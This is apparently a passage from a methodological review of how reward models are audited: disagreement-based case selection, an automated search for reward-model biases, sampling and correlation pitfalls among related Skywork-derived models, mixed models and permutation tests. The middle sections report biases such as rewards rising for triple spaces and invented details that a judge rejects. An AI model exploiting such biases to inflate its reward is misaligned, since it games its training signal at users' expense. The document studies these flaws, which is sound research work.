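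They took prompts from six public tests and had a language model rewrite them into more varied and complex versions, to limit the effect of any overlap with training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated responses with five language models chosen at random from a pool of 20. All ten reward models scored every response, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, they then looked for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

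$$\left|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\right|$$

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better response in 450 cases, the top ten for each of the 45 possible pairs of models. Judging every pair of responses to every prompt would have taken 10,000 decisions. A model won a case if it agreed with Claude and the other model didn't, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. The table shows the seven reward models that also have scores in Malik and colleagues' main results.

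| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Agreement with the PMDC judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led RewardBench 2 but came last in PMDC. The researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the model handles unfamiliar cases. Errors by the judge, Claude, probably don't explain this result. On 200 of the cases, Claude agreed with two other language models at least 95% of the time, and with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

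However, stylistic preferences may explain part of the result. In one published case, a user asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter response higher, while the judge chose the more comprehensive one. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise longer answers. The three V2 models may share this penalty because they share a training pipeline. The judge could then have sided against all three in many cases even if they were no worse at detecting errors.

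The rescaling may also affect which cases PMDC selects. If one extreme score squeezes the rest of model B's scores into a narrow range, the gaps between those scores will be small. The largest discrepancies will then mostly be the cases where model A's gaps are largest, regardless of B's scores. Comparing the models on the cases where A is most confident could give A an advantage.

In five runs with different prompts and language models, the rankings from selected cases hardly changed. Rankings from randomly chosen cases varied much more, but the researchers used only ten cases for each pair of models. If two models are each 75% accurate and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference in accuracy measured on ten random cases has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The comparison therefore shows that selected cases give more stable rankings than random ones when there are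 very few of them, but not that the selected cases are representative, because every run selects them in the same way.

### Searching for biases automatically

PMDC finds cases of disagreement, but the auditor must work out what they have in common. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) used language models to look for such patterns.

A language model reads several responses to a prompt, along with their rewards, and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Another language model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature. The search measures the average change in reward and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response with the feature. Wang and colleagues call a feature a bias if it raises the reward on average but the judge prefers the response with the feature less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising features, asks a language model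 for variations on them, and repeats the process.

They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using synthetic prompts on 20 topics. The strangest result came from prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on political events and figures, where one idea developed over several steps of the search.

| Feature | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
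| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The idea started with a typo in one sampled response. The reward model penalised typos, but the search probably kept the idea because the judge rated them so poorly. Later variations turned it into a feature that raised the reward model's score. The preference for triple spaces also appeared in most conversational topics that called for plain text.

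When users asked about plausible-sounding events that never happened, the search suggested that the reward model favours responses with a short quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested responses with invented details of any kind. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of pairs. A feature that the search identifies may therefore be a special case of a broader bias.

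After many rounds of selection, some features will look like biases only by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriting models, applied a Bonferroni correction, and kept only those that people would find undesirable. This left 17 features from seven topics. On a further set of unseen prompts, ten had statistically significant results for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may include some real biases, since this test used a stricter threshold of 0.01.

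The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, the first step found them most reliably if a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share didn't. A feature that appears in none of the samples can enter only through a later variation. Wang and colleagues tested only Skywork's V2 family, so the results don't show whether other reward models favour triple spaces. But they note that the same setup works for any two models, so replacing the judge with a second reward model would find features that only one of them favours.

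### Estimating how common a difference is

Neither method can show how often two reward models differ on ordinary prompts. Suppose two models score the same 10,000 pairs of responses. Model A gets 10 pairs wrong and model B gets 90 different pairs wrong. On the 100 pairs where they disagree, A agrees with the judge 90% of the time and B 10%, but over all 10,000 pairs their accuracies are 99.9% and 99.1%.

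PMDC's agreement rates have the same problem. The researchers describe them as a measure of absolute reliability on contentious cases, but the average across all ten models is 49.9%. We would expect this if the two models in each comparison nearly always made opposite choices, because exactly one of them would then agree with the judge. The average would be about 50% however good or bad the models were. Skywork's rate of 24.9% means that its model usually lost to these nine opponents on these cases, not that it is wrong three quarters of the time.

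The automated search does not show how often a feature occurs. The 0.41 change in reward for triple spaces comes from responses that a language model rewrote to include them. If a policy almost never writes triple spaces, this bias will rarely affect which of its responses scores highest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model trained on the reward may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike what it normally writes.

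A fresh random sample from the population of interest provides the missing estimate. For a feature such as triple spaces, the auditor can sample ordinary responses and count how many contain it. If none of 475 independent responses contain any, the true rate is probably below about 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The sample has to be new because the responses that suggested the feature tend to make it look more common than it is.

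To estimate the difference in accuracy between two reward models, the auditor can draw pairs of responses at random and judge only those on which the models disagree. When both models choose the same response, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair can't affect the gap. Suppose the models disagree on 89 of 475 random pairs, and the judge agrees with A on 56 and with B on 33. The gap is 23/475, or 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. These 89 judgments give an unbiased estimate of the gap, but estimating each model's own accuracy would also require judging some of the pairs on which they agree.

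The auditor can also make large disagreements more likely to enter the sample without excluding other pairs. If the auditor picks large disagreements with a probability of 50% and all other pairs with a probability of 1%, each selected large disagreement counts as 2 pairs and each of the other selected pairs as 100. The weighted total then estimates the result for the whole pool. Weighting can't make PMDC's existing 450 cases represent the whole pool, because taking only the top ten left every other pair with no chance of selection.

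## Choosing models and generalising beyond them

An auditor who tests ten reward models may want to draw conclusions about open reward models in general. Whether the ten results support such conclusions depends on how the auditor picked the models and how closely related the models are.

### Picking from the top of a leaderboard

Auditors usually pick models with high scores on a public leaderboard. In 2025, Christian and colleagues audited nine models from RewardBench's top twenty, plus the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters, which was 31st. Fein and colleagues chose five "high-quality" models, including the state of the art. Biases in high-ranking models matter more because developers are more likely to use those models. But the top of a leaderboard isn't a random sample of reward models, and a few base models dominate it.

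Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, counted the base models behind RewardBench's top 30 entries in December 2024. About half the entries used a Llama 3.x model (the text gives "more than 50%" and the chart's caption 50%). But when the researchers trained reward models from 40 chat models, the best of a similar size beat the Llama 3.x one by 3 to 14%, so Llama's share of the leaderboard is probably due in part to habit.

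The top of the leaderboard also changed slowly. Christian and colleagues' 2026 study lists the September 2025 ranks of the same ten models. The six highest-ranked had each dropped one place in eight months, so an auditor picking from the top in September would have found largely the same models.

### How selection changes correlations

Auditing only the top-scoring models can hide a relationship between score and bias. Suppose a leaderboard has 150 models with normally distributed scores, and an auditor takes the top 20. The standard deviation of their scores is only about 43% of the full leaderboard's. If score and some bias have a correlation of 0.6 across all 150 models, the expected correlation among the top 20 is about 0.31, which usually isn't statistically significant in a sample that small. A weak correlation among leading models is therefore poor evidence that score and bias are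 unrelated in general.

Selecting models by score can also create a correlation. Suppose the score is the average of a model's safety and reasoning accuracy, and the two are unrelated across the 150 models. A model with poor safety accuracy can reach the top 20 only if it is very good at reasoning. If both accuracies are normally distributed, their correlation among the top 20 would be about −0.69. The auditor might conclude that training for safety damages reasoning, even though the correlation is entirely due to selection.

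Comparisons between base models have the same problem. A reward model can rank highly because of a strong base model or good preference data, so high-ranking models with weaker bases will tend to have better data. A difference between high-ranking Llama-based and Gemma-based models could therefore partly reflect differences in their preference data.

High scores can also come from training data that overlaps with the test. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its preference dataset because their text overlapped heavily with RewardBench's prompts. Three of the ten models in Christian and colleagues' sample were trained on the original data. The overlap probably wasn't the main reason Skywork's Gemma-based model scored well, because the version trained on the cleaned data ranked third in January 2025, above the original in fifth.

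### Shared ancestry in the ten-model sample

The ten models come from five developers, but most of them descend from Skywork's models or share its data, according to their model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with the weights). The models are therefore less independent than the number of developers suggests.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, selected about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources. Skywork used these pairs to train its original Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models, and other developers then built on Skywork's models. Dorka, in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, started QRM-Gemma-2-27B from Skywork's Gemma-based v0.2 model and QRM-Llama3.1-8B from its original Llama-based model. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in the model card for *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, name the same Llama-based model as their starting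 point. All three descendants also have a gating network trained on Skywork's pairs. This network determines how scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity are combined into one.

Ray2333's three models share training data with Skywork's models but don't descend from them. According to its model card, *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* had a final round of training on Skywork's dataset, and Christian and colleagues describe the GRM models in their training comparison the same way.

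ArmoRM is the only model in the sample with no such link. In its model card, Wang, Xiong and colleagues name an earlier reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, as its starting point. They announced ArmoRM in May 2024, before Skywork released its models.

| Reward model | Starting point | Link to Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | Skywork's own model |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B | Skywork's own model |
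| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Model and data |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 2B | Data |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork's own model |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Model and data |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Model and data |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 8B, through an earlier GRM | Data |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Data |
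| ArmoRM | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | None |

Six of the ten reward models are Skywork models or were built on one, and nine were trained on Skywork's data. If Skywork's Llama-based model had learned to penalise a certain word, QRM-Llama3.1-8B and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B could both have inherited the penalty. An auditor who found it in both might count one accident of training as two separate findings.

All ten models' scores had positive skew on the "greatest thing" prompt. If positive and negative skew were equally likely, ten independent models would all skew the same way only about 0.2% of the time. But the sample is closer to five independent groups: Skywork's Gemma line, the Gemma-based GRM, Skywork's Llama line, the two Llama-based GRMs, and ArmoRM. Five independent groups would all skew the same way about 6% of the time.

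Findings of disagreement, however, are stronger when the models are related. The ten models' rankings of the EloEverything items had an average pairwise Kendall's tau of only 0.55, even though nine of the models shared training data. Less closely related models might well disagree more.

### Shared mistakes in language models

The largest study of how relatedness affects errors tested language models rather than reward models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on the HELM questions. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give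 13% and 33%.

A regression then related this agreement rate to what each pair of models had in common. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. Models of similar size also agreed more often.

More accurate models agreed with each other more often, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 13.5 points on HELM. It seems plausible that reward models behave in the same way, since they start from language models, but the study doesn't test this. If they do, an auditor who picks only from the top of a leaderboard gets models that make similar mistakes.

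Model cards may not list every relationship between models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An auditor can run the same check on reward models by looking for pairs that agree almost perfectly on labelled items that both get wrong. Such agreement is a good reason not to count the two models as independent, though it doesn't prove that one descends from the other.

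### How many independent models there are

Related models make an average less certain in the same way as related prompts. If every pair of results from $m$ reward models has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent models. Dividing $m$ by this factor gives the effective sample size:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

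Ten models with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. A hundred such models would be equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 2. If $\rho$ were 0.2, ten models would be equivalent to about 3.6, and the limit would be 5.

The correlation $\rho$ describes how strongly models drawn from the wider population tend to be above or below average together on the measured bias. This is different from the correlation between two models' scores across answers. The ten results alone aren't enough to estimate $\rho$. If Skywork's data had pushed nine models in the same direction, that dependence would bring their results close together and make the usual standard error too small. An auditor has to estimate $\rho$ from models outside the group, or try several plausible values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

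Using a single $\rho$ is also a simplification, because QRM-Gemma-2-27B is probably much more similar to its parent than to ArmoRM. The formula applies to an average over all the models, so it doesn't directly give the uncertainty in a comparison between families. When the auditor subtracts one family's average from the other's, an influence that shifts all ten models equally cancels, but an influence shared by several models in one family does not.

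### Treating prompts and models as samples together

To generalise to both new prompts and new models, an auditor can fit a mixed model, a regression that combines fixed effects with random ones. Let $y_{mp}$ be what reward model $m$ shows on prompt $p$, such as how much higher it ranks communion words than agency words. Let $g_m$ be 1 for Gemma-based models and 0 for Llama-based ones. Then

$$y_{mp} = \mu + \beta g_m + a_m + b_p + d_p g_m + c_{mp}$$

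The fixed effect $\beta$ is the average difference between the families. The other terms after $\mu$ are random draws. The term $a_m$ is how far a model is from its family's average, $b_p$ is the effect of the prompt on all models, $d_p$ is how much the family difference changes with the prompt, and $c_{mp}$ is whatever remains. The random effects are called crossed because every model receives every prompt.

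With four Gemma-based models, six Llama-based models and $P$ prompts, the variance of the estimated family difference is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{6}\right)\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{P} + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{6}\right)\frac{\sigma_c^2}{P}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the matching random effect. More prompts shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error can't fall below $\sqrt{5/12}$, or about 0.65 model standard deviations, where a model standard deviation ($\sigma_a$) is the typical spread among models from the same family. For example, if $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are 1 and $\sigma_d$ is 0.5, the standard error is 1.04 with one prompt, 0.70 with ten, 0.66 with 54 and 0.65 with a thousand.

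The auditor also has to estimate the spread from only ten models, so a family difference needs to be about 1.5 model standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. Adding only Llama-based models wouldn't help much, because with four Gemma-based models the standard error would stay above 0.5 however many were added. Halving the standard error to 0.32 would take 16 Gemma-based and 24 Llama-based models.

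These figures assume that the models are independent. If models within each of the five groups instead have a correlation of 0.8, and models in different groups are uncorrelated, the limit rises from 0.65 to 0.95, mostly because three of the four Gemma-based models belong to Skywork's line.

The 2026 word audit reported an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43 for agency and communion, but doesn't specify which standard deviation it used. If it used the standard deviation between models, the difference between the families is smaller than its own standard error. A standard deviation that also included variation between prompts would be larger, so the same difference might exceed 0.40 to 0.43 when measured in standard deviations between models.

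Christian and colleagues fitted a mixed model in that study, with the data grouped by reward model, but they don't state whether it allowed the gap between agency and communion to vary from one reward model to another. Reward models differ mainly in that gap, because none can rank both agency and communion words highly when the ranking contains no other words. A mixed model that lets only the overall rank vary would therefore miss most of the variation between them. If the analysis ignored variation in the gap, it would treat repeated prompts to one reward model as independent evidence about its family, and the p-values would be too small.

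### The smallest p-value that shuffling can give

A permutation test checks how unusual a difference is by shuffling labels. The auditor reassigns the "Gemma" and "Llama" labels among the ten models in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are

$$\binom{10}{4} = 210$$

ways to choose which four models are labelled "Gemma". One of them is the real assignment, so the p-value can't be below 1/210, or about .005, however large the difference is.

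In the one-word results from 2025, for example, eight of the ten models put a version of "love" first, and both exceptions were Llama-based. Both exceptions fall in the Llama group in 70 of the 210 possible assignments of family labels, so this apparent difference between the families would appear a third of the time if the labels were unrelated to the results (p = 1/3).

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues reported permutation-test p-values below .001 for all five moral foundations on the positive prompts. Shuffling family labels among ten models can't produce p-values that low. Reaching even their corrected significance threshold of .00125 would take at least 12 models. They therefore seem to have shuffled something more numerous than models, such as the 270 results from ten models on 27 prompts. They don't state what they shuffled in the paper or its appendices, although the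 published code should show it.

If so, the tests treated 27 wordings of a question put to one reward model almost as if they were answers from 27 models. The p-values would then be good evidence that, on these prompts, these ten models differ by family more than chance variation between prompts would explain. They wouldn't show that the next Gemma-based reward model will favour communion words. The study's stronger evidence for a general effect comes from its comparisons of base models and from its training experiments.

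Shuffling individual models also overstates the evidence, because it treats QRM-Gemma-2-27B and its parent as independent. An auditor could instead shuffle the five groups, two based on Gemma and three on Llama. But there are only ten ways to assign them, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, and even a perfect separation between the families wouldn't be statistically significant at the 5% level.

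### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten models form 45 pairs, and an auditor can calculate a similarity such as Kendall's tau for each pair. This can make a small audit look much larger. Each model belongs to nine pairs, so one unusual model lowers nine of the 45 similarities.

Write the similarity between models $i$ and $j$ as

$$t_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$$

where $u_i$ is how much model $i$ tends to resemble the others and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. Suppose the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.10, and half of their variance comes from the $u$ terms. Treating the pairs as independent gives the average similarity a standard error of 0.015. The correct figure is 0.033, so the 45 pairs are worth about nine independent observations.

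The same problem affects tests of whether models from the same family are more similar. With four Gemma-based and six Llama-based models, 21 pairs are from the same family and 24 are mixed. Shuffling the "same" and "mixed" labels among the 45 pairs would be invalid, because most of the trillions of possible arrangements could never occur. If A and B are from the same family, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. A valid test shuffles the family labels among the models and works out the pairs again each time, so there are again only 210 assignments and the minimum p-value is about .005. This limit also applies to the 2025 audit's regression of similarity on base model.

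Large studies that compare pairs of models also need to account for pairs that share a model. Kim and colleagues' 349 language models form 60,726 pairs, and each model appears in 348 of them. If the standard errors in their regression treat the pairs as independent, they are too small, although the main patterns also appeared on a second leaderboard.

An auditor can estimate the uncertainty of an average similarity by leaving out one model at a time, along with all its pairs, and seeing how much the average changes. Resampling models with replacement also works, but the auditor has to drop pairs made of two copies of the same model, because their perfect similarity would inflate the average.

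### From checkpoints to recipes

Even a perfect measurement of a checkpoint doesn't show what its training recipe usually produces, since another seed would have given different weights. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an older Google language model, with different seeds. They also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty due to both the seeds and the test items.

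To compare two reward-model recipes, an auditor trains each with several seeds and scores the same prompts with every checkpoint. The auditor then samples at random with replacement, drawing checkpoints from each recipe's runs and one set of prompts for both recipes, and calculates the difference between the recipes in this sample. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error. If the training runs come in matched pairs, for instance because both runs in a pair start from the same pretrained checkpoint, the auditor draws whole pairs.

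Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and sampling 475 prompts contributes a standard error of 2.0 points to the difference in accuracy between two recipes. The total standard error is then 2.4 points with one seed per recipe and 2.1 with five. Extra seeds help more when there are many prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the total standard error is 1.5 points with one seed per recipe and 0.8 with five.

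The method needs more than one checkpoint per recipe, but most public reward models have only one. Every draw then returns the same checkpoint, so the standard error leaves out variation between seeds. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds in their own training runs, which lets others reproduce the checkpoints but doesn't show how much another seed would change them. Even with five seeds, the bootstrap makes the part of the standard error that comes from seeds about 11% too small.

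Running Skywork's recipe on Gemma with twenty-five seeds would also show only what that recipe tends to produce, not what happens when a developer trains Gemma on other data or with another loss. A claim about Gemma-based reward models in general needs a sample of recipes, and the four Gemma-based models in the ten-model audit were trained with few independent recipes.

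## Separating data effects from base-model effects in public reward models

In the word audits, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models ranked words for agency and communion differently. Their developers may have trained them on different preferences, or the base models may already have differed. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick treated the influence of the base model as an open question in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). They also suggested that the base model could affect which preferences a reward model learns from a dataset. If so, the effect of the data depends on the base model.

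### What "base model" and "training data" include

A base model combines at least five ingredients that could affect a reward model's scores:

- the architecture, meaning the design of the network's layers
- the tokenizer
- the pretraining text
- the pretraining seed
- the instruction tuning, which often uses preference data of its own

"Training data" can mean either the preference data used to train the reward model or the text used to pretrain the base model. An auditor who finds that the base model matters more than the preference data hasn't shown that data is unimportant, because the base model's influence could come entirely from its pretraining text.

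The effect of instruction tuning is the easiest to isolate, because several developers have tuned the same pretrained model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from six versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built on the pretrained version scored 72.9 on RewardBench, and the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 83.2. Two others, built on Ai2's Tulu 3 after its first and last stages of tuning, scored 84.2 and 80.2. All six versions come from one pretraining run, so neither the architecture nor the pretraining text can explain these gaps.

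Pretraining text is much harder to study because developers rarely disclose it. Ahrabian and colleagues tried to estimate what text several models were pretrained on by measuring the probability each model assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia. Adding these estimates to five other predictors cut the average error in predicting reward-model performance from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that pretraining text matters, but the measure also reflects other differences between models. A better language model assigns higher probabilities even to text outside its training data, and a tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces tends to make each piece easier to predict.

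### If two laboratories exchanged their pretraining text

Suppose Google trained a Gemma network on Meta's pretraining text and Meta trained a Llama network on Google's, with nothing else changed. A third developer would then train reward models from these two base models and the two originals, using identical preference data. The table gives invented results for how much higher each reward model ranks communion words than agency words.

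| | Google's text | Meta's text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma network | 10 | 2 |
| Llama network | 8 | 0 |

The original Gemma and Llama models differ by 10 points. Changing the training text accounts for 8 of those points and changing the architecture accounts for 2, so a model with Llama's architecture trained on Gemma's text would behave almost like Gemma.

If the 2 and the 8 were swapped, the network would account for 8 points and the text for 2, but the original models would still score 10 and 0. Because only those two combinations of network and text exist, no comparison between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models can distinguish the two cases, however many models the auditor includes.

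Even the full exchange wouldn't separate the effects of architecture, tokenizer and instruction tuning, because each laboratory would keep its own version of all three. If these three ingredients and the text each had two versions, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the existing families cover two of them. Estimating the four separate effects would take at least five combinations, even without interactions or random variation.

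A developer choosing between Llama and Gemma may not need to separate these effects, since each model comes with both its pretraining data and its architecture. Separating them matters to someone who wants to prevent an unwanted preference, because filtering the pretraining text would do little if the architecture caused the preference.

### The similarity regression

In their 2025 audit, Christian and colleagues used regression to test which shared features made reward models rank tokens alike. They calculated Kendall's tau between the ten models on the "greatest thing" prompt, then tried to predict it from four measures of similarity. Two of these were 1 if the models shared a base model or a developer, and 0 otherwise. The other two were

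$$\frac{1}{1 + |\text{size}_i - \text{size}_j|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1 + |\text{rank}_i - \text{rank}_j|}$$

where size is in billions of parameters and rank is the position on RewardBench. Neighbours on the leaderboard have a rank similarity of 0.5, and models nine places apart have one of 0.1.

Leaderboard rank, base model, developer and size each predicted tau on their own (p < .001). When all four were in one regression, rank accounted for most of the association (p < .0001). The base model had a p-value between .05 and .10, and developer and size were further from significance. A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes predictors in search of the best combination, kept rank and base model, with coefficients of 0.69 and 0.05. Together they explained 80% of the variance (R² = 0.80). The researchers' 2026 paper cites an R² of 0.27 for the base model.

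The two coefficients are on different scales. If the outcome is tau itself, sharing a base model adds 0.05 to the prediction, and moving two models from 29 ranks apart, the largest gap in the sample, to neighbouring ranks adds 0.32. Rank still has the larger association, but by less than the factor of 14 between the raw coefficients. The p-values are also too small if the regression treated pairs that share a model as independent.

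Rank's apparent strength could partly be an artefact of the diagonal in the ten-by-ten table of correlations, where each model is compared with itself and tau is always 1. These entries are uninformative, but the description of the regression doesn't mention removing them. Keeping them would favour rank, because only the diagonal entries have a rank similarity of 1, while different models can share a base model, developer or size.

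Including the table's diagonal, where each model is compared with itself, could have a large effect on R². If every pair of different models had the same tau, rank would be unrelated to how similar they were, but a regression on the full table using the ten models' actual ranks would still give rank an R² of 0.80. The match with the published figure may be a coincidence, and the published code should show whether the diagonal was included.

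### Why adjusting for leaderboard rank is doubtful

Even if the regression excluded the diagonal, leaderboard rank would be a poor variable to hold constant, because base model and preference data both affect a reward model's score, which determines its rank. Malik and colleagues found both effects when they trained reward models from various bases on two preference datasets. Skywork's data helped most with safety and with keeping answers on topic, while the Tulu data was better for factuality. On maths the base model mattered far more, and reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

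Adjusting for rank can remove a real effect of the base model. If a base model's better understanding of language raises the reward model's score and also changes how it ranks words, comparing only reward models of equal rank hides some of that change.

Adjusting for score can also make model family appear to affect bias when it doesn't. Suppose a Gemma base adds 5 points to a model's score, and good preference data adds 5 points and removes some bias. A Llama-based model scores 80 with poor data and 85 with good data, while a Gemma-based model scores 85 and 90. Models trained on the same data are equally biased in both families. But of the two models that score 85, the Gemma-based one has the poor data and the Llama-based one has the good data, so comparing models with equal scores would make Gemma look more biased.

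In this sample, rank is also closely tied to the base model. The models ranked second, third and fifth are all based on Gemma 2 27B, and those ranked tenth to twelfth are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The next three in the sample, ranked 17th, 19th and 20th, are also Llama-based. In all nine pairs of models ranked within three places of each other, both models therefore come from the same family, and in seven of those pairs they are also the same size.

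Each of the six highest-ranked models is a Skywork model or was built on one, so a large coefficient for rank could reflect a shared base, shared later training, or both.

Neither figure for the base model measures its causal effect. The R² of 0.27 also reflects factors that tend to accompany a shared base, such as size and developer. The coefficient of 0.05 is adjusted for a variable that the base model partly determines.

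### Public pairs that share preference data

A more direct approach is to compare two reward models that a developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models. Differences in preference data then can't explain the gap between them, although the two base models may have learned different things from the same data.

Liu and colleagues documented such a pair in 2024. They trained Skywork's Gemma-based and Llama-based models on the same 80,000 preference pairs for two epochs (full passes through the data), with the same batch size, optimiser and type of learning-rate schedule. But the Gemma-based model has 27 billion parameters and the Llama-based one has 8 billion, and the learning rate for the Llama-based model was twice as high. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the two models as differing mainly in scale, though an auditor interested in values might say they differ mainly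 in family. Because they differ in both, comparing them can't separate the effect of family from that of size.

The two smallest models in the ten-model audit, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, are a better match. They are similar in size, and according to Christian and colleagues the developer used the same preference data for both. Their contrast between "love" and "freedom" is therefore fairly good evidence that the base model matters. However, the GRM method keeps the base model's language head and penalises changes that would damage its ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also preserve the base model's biases. If so, the difference between the two models could be larger than ordinary training would leave.

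The developer of the QRM models also released a Gemma-based and a Llama-based version, but this pair is a weaker match because the two models differ in size and started from Skywork models trained on different versions of Skywork's data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes two 8B models, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. In the RewardBench 2 results from Malik and colleagues, the Llama-based model scored 66.3% on precise instruction following and the Qwen-based model 50.0%, but their maths scores were almost the same (77.6% and 77.0%). Since the two models share a pipeline and size, differences between the base models probably explain most of the gap in instruction following. The series has no Gemma-based model, so it can't be used to test the contrast between love and freedom.

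The same series also includes an experimental version that keeps the Llama base but adds preference pairs whose original labels the developers had reversed. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the standard Llama-based model averaged 80.0, the experimental version 83.4 and the Qwen-based model 73.3. Changing the base lowered the average by 6.7 points, and changing the data raised it by 3.4. These differences depend on which two bases and which two datasets the auditor compares, so they don't show that base models matter more than data in general. A much worse dataset could easily have changed the average by more than the change of base did.

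Among larger models, the Llama and Gemma pair closest in size comes from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which trained models from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's data with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Auditing those two checkpoints would avoid both main weaknesses of Skywork's own pair.

| Pair | What it holds fixed | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
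| Skywork: Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B | Developer, preference data, epochs, batch size | Family, size, learning rate |
| QRM: Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B | Developer, general method | Family, size, version of Skywork's data |
| GRM: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B | Developer, preference data, general method | Family, a small difference in size |
| Skywork V2: Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Developer, training pipeline, size | Family |
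| *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*: Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Preference data, learning rate, epochs, batch size | Family, a small difference in size |

"Family" in the last column covers all five ingredients of the base model. Each pair also has only one checkpoint per base, so some of the difference could come from randomness in reward-model training.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

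If reward models inherit a preference from their base models, the base models should show it before any reward training. In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the bases of the two GRM models. They used the same 54 prompts as the word audit, but ranked words by each language model's next-token probabilities. The test covered the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

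The instruction-tuned models differed in the same way as the reward models. On the positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. An analysis of variance found a strong interaction between word type, prompt type and model (F = 58.3, p < .001).

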